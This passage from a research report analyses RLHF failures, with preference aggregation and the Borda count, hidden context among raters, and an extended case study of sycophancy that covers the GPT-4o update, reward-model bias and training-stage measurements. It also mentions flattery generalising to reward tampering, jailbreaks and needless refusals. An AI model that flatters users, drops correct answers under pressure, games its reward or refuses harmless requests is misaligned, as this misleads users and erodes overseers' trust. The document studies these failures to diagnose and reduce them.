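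However, removing the reward model solves only part of the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the comparisons directly to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. Without a KL penalty, that policy would produce A, B and C a third of the time each. This treats the groups equally, but whichever response a user receives, two thirds of the raters would have preferred the same alternative. This happens because the groups want different things and the user gets only one answer, so no component is responsible.

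Cycles may be common. Under the assumptions in *Statistical Impossibility*, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, provided there are at least three raters. But a cycle among poor responses would do little harm, since a trained policy would rarely generate them.

### Hidden context

Disagreement among raters can distort a reward model even without a preference cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood, the instructions, or information only the rater can see. The stage taxonomy divides these causes between human feedback and the reward model, but here they are grouped together because they have the same effect on the model's fit.

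Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning scores, ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, and 𝒜 is the set of responses, the Borda count of *a* is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Casper and colleagues write that when preferences differ, the majority wins. This is true with two responses but may not be with three. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one, and developers add a near-copy of the long answer that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. The short answer beats each long answer 60% of the time. The original long answer beats the short one 40% of the time and its copy 100% of the time, for an average win rate of 70%. It now gets the highest score, even though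 60% of raters still prefer the short answer.

Near-copies are common in RLHF because developers often sample several responses from one model. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers then have to define "close". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one.

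The Borda count also ignores how strongly people care, which is the information lost in Casper and colleagues' example of the inattentive evaluator. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Yet mentioning the grant would do more good on average, because it helps low-income students greatly and barely inconveniences the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from any number of such comparisons. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people who hold them are extreme.

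Better data can recover some of the missing information. One comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough under fairly mild conditions. Changing how feedback is collected may therefore remedy a problem that Casper and colleagues classify under the reward model.

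Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their idea on a public dataset from Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the reward model's combined training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. The researchers also trained a distributional model, which gives each response a range of scores instead of one. Its cautious version uses a score near the bottom of that range. They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful answers out of a chatbot.

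| Reward model | Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model also detected the hidden context without being given any information about it. The visible text explained 63% of the variation in its scores for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two combined.

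The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so the table shows what the reward models would encourage, not how a chatbot would behave. The cautious score gives more weight to whichever objective or group rates a response lowest. This is useful against jailbreaks but could also suppress harmless answers that a minority dislikes.

### Whom to ask and how to count

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) turns these difficulties into design questions about who gives feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, have worked on such questions since long before RLHF. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of combining rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one person a dictator, so developers have to decide which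 condition to relax.

The choice of rule can determine the winner. In one example, 23 voters rank three options:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C for having the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. An ordinary reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would score C highest, so its developers would have picked a voting rule and might never know it.

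Even cleaning the data can change the rule for combining raters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace raters' separate choices on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these comparisons they win, however narrow the majorities.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule explicit. A panel could rank the responses to each prompt, and developers could combine the rankings by a published method before training the reward model. Or a model could predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response, and developers could combine the predictions for a representative sample. In the Pell Grant example, the second method would let developers correct for having too many wealthy raters. But the predictions would probably be least reliable for the groups that supplied the fewest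 ratings.

Raters may also answer strategically. Suppose one person thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what that person wants. Using the median removes the incentive, because the result is 6 either way. A careless rater might also give a 0, but better training would help only with carelessness.

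### "Helpful, honest and harmless"

The instructions to raters also contain value judgements. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues "pragmatically defined" an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless". In *Helpful, harmless, honest* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues argue that this avoids the ethical question. Raters may use inconsistent standards, and some may reward style over substance. In one experiment that paper cites, people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

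They also object to asking raters which response is less harmful, because both may be harmful. Only differences between scores count, so a rater who chooses the milder of two harmful answers raises its score without recording that it was unacceptable. Including a safe response in the comparison would help, but raters would still judge examples in isolation, and many harms depend on who uses a system and where.

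*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, argues that even a globally diverse group of raters has a reason to guess what its mostly Western employers want rather than express its own values. A chatbot trained on those guesses could spread the values and language of dominant groups to its users. The 2024 version supports this mainly with argument and earlier research, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is. A company could test for the effect by telling some raters that the client is local and others that it is American, and comparing their choices.

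Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that the stage taxonomy covers only the technical side of training, not how people interact with the finished system. They accept that RLHF has improved language models, but think value alignment can't be achieved by technical means alone. In their 2024 version, they recommend smaller systems with limited purposes, whose requirements people can debate and check. Changes to the raters, reward model or policy can't provide that remedy, because it involves deciding what to build.

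### Are these problems with RLHF?

Questions about values arise with any training method, so one could argue that a list of RLHF's problems need not include them. Casper and colleagues partly agree, since they trace the problem of a diverse society to alignment in general, but they still list it.

Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by written principles, is a good test of this reply. Conitzer and colleagues observe that someone still has to decide who writes the principles and how. Halpern and colleagues add that writing a constitution already involves combining people's views, and that applying it requires discretion when principles conflict. Replacing human comparisons with AI judgements therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats such disagreement as a challenge to political legitimacy as well as to moral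 justification. If so, a better voting rule won't satisfy people who dispute the company's right to run the process.

The reply is convincing about disagreement but not about how RLHF handles it. The advantage that near-copies gave the long answer came from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a particular set of comparisons. Developers can change both the model and the comparisons without giving up RLHF. A list of RLHF's problems should therefore include the voting rule, even if it leaves out disagreement itself.

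### When everyone agrees

Sorting by values works badly for failures that don't depend on anyone's values. Even if all raters wanted short, correct answers and always chose them, the policy could still exploit an error in the reward model, stop updating or learn a goal that fits only its training prompts.

Technical faults can also look like disputes about values. If a reward model could assign any score to any response, Bradley-Terry training would respect unanimity by scoring one response above another whenever every rater preferred it. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response, and Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can reverse the order even of a pair on which all raters agree. The parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong. A company that saw the error might recruit a more diverse group of raters when it needed a reward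 model that could represent the preferences it had already collected. Testing the reward model separately on unanimous pairs would help reveal the mistake.

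## One failure sorted five ways: sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. A chatbot is sycophantic if it praises a weak essay because the user wrote it, or drops a correct answer because the user objects. Raters, reward models and trained policies can all contribute, and researchers have measured sycophancy at almost every step of training. The same evidence can therefore be classified under each of the five taxonomies.

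### What researchers found in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

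The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in human feedback data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response the rater chose. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

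Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared its score for a persuasive response that agreed with the user against its scores for two truthful responses, one a bare correction and the other a correction with an explanation. The agreeing response scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model, so these rates apply to unusually convincing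 sycophantic responses.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made it less common to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating the user's mistake about a poem's author and giving biased feedback became more common. The two procedures used different models and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

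### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt two days later and began restoring the previous version the next day.

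OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

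A small change in weights can have this effect even if the signals stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 above a flattering one, and users' thumbs ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it trails by 0.01, and training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its signals, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither of its two accounts reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs ratings is uncertain.

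Before release, the model generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, including evaluations of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured it either. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

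OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, differs slightly in emphasis. It attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a fixed reward makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with probability *p*. In the ideal trained policy, that probability changes by

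$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z}$$

Here *m*_agree is the average of e^(*r*/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, *m*_correct is the same average over its corrections, and *Z* is the average over all its responses. Sycophancy increases exactly when *m*_agree is larger than *m*_correct.

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing response scores 0.1 above every correction, and β is 0.1, the trained policy agrees 54% of the time. If corrections score 0.1 higher instead, agreement falls to 14%. If the starting model agrees only 0.1% of the time, a reward with the same bias towards agreement raises that to 0.3%. A model that is already confident of the facts therefore has some protection from a bad reward.

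Average scores can be misleading when optimization is strong. Suppose all corrections score 0, 99% of agreeing responses score −0.1, and the remaining 1% score 1. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and at a β of 1 their share falls from 30% to 28%. At a β of 0.1, where optimization is stronger, the few high-scoring ones raise that share to 99%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward's bias depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. If they choose agreement 60% of the time on 90% of the pairs and 1% of the time on the rest, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward then slightly favours correction, even though raters favour agreement on most pairs, because near-unanimous rejection of agreement on a few pairs outweighs a mild preference for it on the others.

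To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then used a reward model to pick the best of *N* responses from an ordinary fine-tuned model. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The 64 responses of each kind were generated with instructions to agree or to correct, so the 30% to 40% figure might differ for answers that a chatbot writes without such instructions.

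### Measurements from 2026

Not all agreement is sycophantic, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader assess whether each user's claim was valid before judging the response. In three preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (ratings from five countries). The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, though, people favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

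The same researchers tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026, on prompts written to elicit unwarranted agreement. Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini and 7 on average. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often people encounter sycophancy in ordinary use.

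Two other teams used open models whose developers had released versions from several points in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families on three benchmarks and found that preference training (DPO or a related method) raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four involved OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model.

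| OLMo 3: sycophantic responses | Pretrained | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Even in this family, most of the final level was present before preference training. The largest later increase was in agreement with opinions, and it came from the last stage, which used verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already had preference training. Human preferences may therefore have influenced the fine-tuned models indirectly.

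*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy because they measured two different behaviours. One is being swayed by a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model tested did this, and was swayed more by a professor than by an unreliable stranger. The other is dropping an answer when the user objects. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped them more often.

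The high pushback figure for pretrained OLMo 3 seems to contradict this. But Yang and colleagues graded written answers after up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, whereas Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and one plain objection. Preference training also had mixed effects in the second study, making Tülu 3 less likely to give in and OLMo 2 more likely.

### By stage: raters who err or are misled

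Casper and colleagues mention sycophancy under three entries in their taxonomy: biased evaluators, evaluators who can be misled, and policies that seek power. The classifications under the other four schemes are this report's own, made by applying each scheme's sorting rule to the evidence.

The two entries for evaluators imply different causes of sycophancy. A biased rater rewards agreement because they share the user's belief or want to be supportive, while a misled rater wants the truth but can't recognize it. Sharma's crowdworkers had no internet access and did worse on harder misconceptions, which fits the second explanation. More representative raters wouldn't solve that problem, but reference material and expert help might.

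Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses, because they may believe the misconceptions in their own questions. A company could test this by showing the same responses to the prompt writers and to independent raters, with and without fact-checking tools. If the independent raters had a weaker preference for agreement even without the tools, shared beliefs would be the likely cause. If only the tools weakened that preference, the raters had been misled.

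The company could test whether feedback contributes to sycophancy by having experts correct every comparison that involved a false claim, then training a new reward model and policy with all other settings unchanged. If sycophancy fell, the original labels had contributed to it. If the reward model still scored agreement too highly, the problem would lie in how it generalized from correct labels. If the reward model scored correcting users above agreeing with them, but the policy was still sycophantic, the problem would likely lie in the policy.

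For the open models, sycophancy may come from a stage the taxonomy doesn't list, fine-tuning on example answers. Yang and colleagues searched the training data using a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were collections of example answers. Training also used 7 to 43 times as many of these examples as preference pairs. The closest entry in the taxonomy is biases from the pretrained model, so a developer who treats the stages as a checklist could relabel every comparison without checking the example answers. The search shows only an association. Filtering the example answers and retraining would test whether they cause the sycophancy.

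### By mismatch: approval on both sides of the test

Sorting by mismatched objectives draws attention to which measures rose, which fell and which were missing. In the GPT-4o episode, the offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, the expert testers' impressions were less favourable, and there was no score for sycophancy. Thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the A/B tests, so a model that had become too good at winning approval would have done well on both.

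The predicted cause is a gap between what the reward and release tests measured and what OpenAI wanted the model to do. The repair is an evaluation that doesn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a launch. A simple test, which needs no further training, is to ask the old and new models questions with known answers, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, and compare how much accuracy each model loses when the suggestion is included.

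That test would reveal the gap but not its source. To find that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, then with the signal but without the memory changes, and so on, running the same evaluations each time. Relabelling comparisons, as the stage taxonomy suggests, might not help, because the labels could all be accurate reports of what users liked and the reward could have weighted them wrongly.

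Measured sycophancy also depends on the test. Yao and colleagues separate how far a user's claim moves a model from how strongly the model already favored its answer. They measure both in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of one answer over another. If a user's suggestion shifts two models by 2 toward a wrong answer, a model whose correct answer led by 1 will switch, and one whose answer led by 3 won't. Counting switches makes the second model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Training after pretraining widened these leads by a factor of roughly 2 to 20. A model's switch rate can therefore fall because the model favors its initial answers more strongly, including wrong ones.

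### By type: a rewarded response or a learned habit of pleasing

If the reward favoured agreeing with false claims, the objective was wrong. This is the natural way to describe the GPT-4o update and the 30% to 40% of questions on which public reward models scored agreement higher. The fix is to change the labels or the reward.

Correct feedback could also teach a model to be sycophantic, a possibility Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise for datasets with many valid claims. If users are right in 95% of the training prompts that contain a claim, agreement correctly earns a high reward almost every time, and "agree with the user" fits the data nearly as well as "agree when the user is right". A model that learned the simpler rule would have learned the wrong goal. Relabelling would not help, because the labels are already correct. Developers would need more prompts in which the user is mistaken.

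The two explanations predict different results on prompts left out of training. A developer could hold out prompts that contain false claims and for which the reward model scores correction clearly above agreement. If the objective was the only problem, training should leave agreement on these prompts unchanged or reduce it. If agreement rises there too, the policy has learned something broader than what the reward model scores highly.

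Some results look like a general habit. When a user objected and named another answer, OLMo 2 gave up even its most firmly held correct answers every time. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should give up an uncertain answer more readily than a certain one. Qwen2.5 did give up uncertain answers more readily, so training a chatbot doesn't inevitably produce the habit. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose during training on verifiable rewards, which also suggests that something spread, but the researchers couldn't score that stage's data for sycophancy. In the experiment by Denison and colleagues, flattery occasionally spread much further, to reward tampering.

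Both descriptions can be true of the same chatbot. Real preference data contain some comparisons that reward false agreement and many that reward justified agreement, so a developer may need to correct the first and balance the second.

### By exploitation: agreeable wording or a particular judge

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, sycophancy could count as exploiting a surface feature, if the policy uses warm, agreeing phrases with everyone because they raise the score. It could also count as exploiting the evaluator, if the policy tailors its answer to the person or model that will judge it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings blur this distinction because the user is also the judge.

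The effect of user profiles fits tailoring better than a fixed flattering style. A profile that matched the prompt raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. But the researchers wrote each prompt for a particular persona, so the wrong profile may have been irrelevant to the claim. There was also no indication that the person described would rate the answers. The result therefore shows that the models adapt to users but doesn't establish that they do so to obtain a reward.

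Whether the exploited weakness is broad or specific, the predicted cause is a scoring error, which can be tested directly by swapping the reward model. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 responses to each misconception with a model instructed to be sycophantic, then compared ways of choosing the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A hypothetical perfect scorer, which always picked a truthful response if there was one, would have done so about 25% of the time. The reward model chose better when the researchers placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation, so it evidently had some of the information it needed but didn't use it by default.

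Bhattacharjee and colleagues swapped the scoring rule during training. They used an AI judge to train the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, one rubric emphasized it and another emphasized its opposite. The rubric emphasizing social harmony, for instance, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

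| Judge's rubric | Unwarranted agreement after 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasizes its opposite | 36.9% |

The gap between the two kinds of rubric grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000, so training amplified the judge's bias. Yet even rubrics that emphasized the opposite left more than a third of the responses sycophantic. If exploiting the judge were the whole explanation, swapping the judge should have changed much more than it did. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

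Another comparison varies the optimization strength. If the policy exploits a scoring error, sycophancy should grow with optimization on the prompts where the error occurs, as it did in the best-of-*N* experiment. Sycophancy learned from example answers should be present before any optimization against the reward.

The repair that fits this diagnosis is to correct the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false claims that stops training from making a model more sycophantic:

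$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

In the example where agreement always scored 0.1 higher, λ is 0.1. The penalty prevents amplification, but the trained policy still agrees 30% of the time, as the starting model did. The penalty also needs a detector for agreement with false claims, and the policy could learn to exploit that detector's mistakes, for instance by selectively choosing facts to endorse a claim. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* sampling.

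### By values: approval now or advice worth having

OpenAI's first explanation, that it relied too heavily on short-term feedback, fits best among the disputes about values. Someone who shares a business plan may enjoy the chatbot's praise and click the thumbs-up, then wish six months later that it had pointed out the plan's flaw. The rating was sincere, and the reward model may have predicted it perfectly. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' scheme, the assumption that fails is that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences.

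Better raters or a more accurate reward model wouldn't help with that. The fix is to train for something other than immediate approval, such as the standards of a good adviser or the user's judgement after the outcome is known. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, because no single default could suit everyone. Offering that choice addresses disagreement between users, but it might also let people who like flattery get more of it.

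To test this diagnosis, a company could ask users to rate an answer immediately and again several weeks later, then train a reward model on each set of ratings. If the later ratings produced a less sycophantic policy, the timing of the ratings was part of the problem. But users would know more by the second rating, so the company should tell some of them the facts before the first. If that alone removed the preference for flattery, the users had been misled, and the stage taxonomy's entry would describe the problem better. If informed users still preferred flattery at first and regretted it later, their preferences had changed. If they never regretted it, the company would have to decide whether to give people something they consistently want but it considers bad for them.

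The choice of raters also matters. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured responses that agreed, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them. The two groups answered in different settings and saw different prompts, so the contrast doesn't show that their values differ. Having both groups judge the same responses would test whether they do.

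### Four more failures

The same rules give equally mixed results for other familiar problems. In the table, † marks a diagnosis taken from a source: Singhal and colleagues on length, Casper and colleagues on lost variety and attacks against finished models, and Siththaranjan and colleagues on raters' conflicting criteria. The other entries are this report's own applications of the rules. Lambert also attributes some needless refusals to system prompts, which aren't part of any training stage.

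| Sorting rule | Excessive length | Needless refusals | Loss of output diversity | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Reward model: it overrates long answers† | Human feedback: guidelines lead raters to reward too much caution | Policy: it concentrates on a few high-scoring responses† | Policy: a hostile prompt can defeat a model trained on correct rewards† |
| Mismatched measures | The reward rises but usefulness doesn't | The reward rises but users' ratings fall | The reward scores single responses, while diversity is a property of a set | Ordinary tests look good but attacks succeed |
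| Type of failure | Wrong objective: length itself earns reward | Either: raters rewarded refusals, or the model learned to avoid alarming words | Wrong objective if people want variety; otherwise not a failure | Wrongly learned goal if the model could refuse but helps instead |
| What the policy exploits | Surface feature: length | Surface feature: cautious wording | **No place:** the policy needn't exploit any error | **No place:** the attacker exploits the policy |
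| Whose values | Users want different amounts of detail | Raters value caution more than users do | One reward favours common tastes over rarer ones | Raters applied conflicting criteria†; **no place** if they all agreed |
| **Main disagreement** | Correct the score, or let users choose the length? | Rewrite the guidelines, or add harmless prompts that sound dangerous? | Weaken the optimization, or represent more groups? | Train on more attacks, or separate the raters' criteria? |
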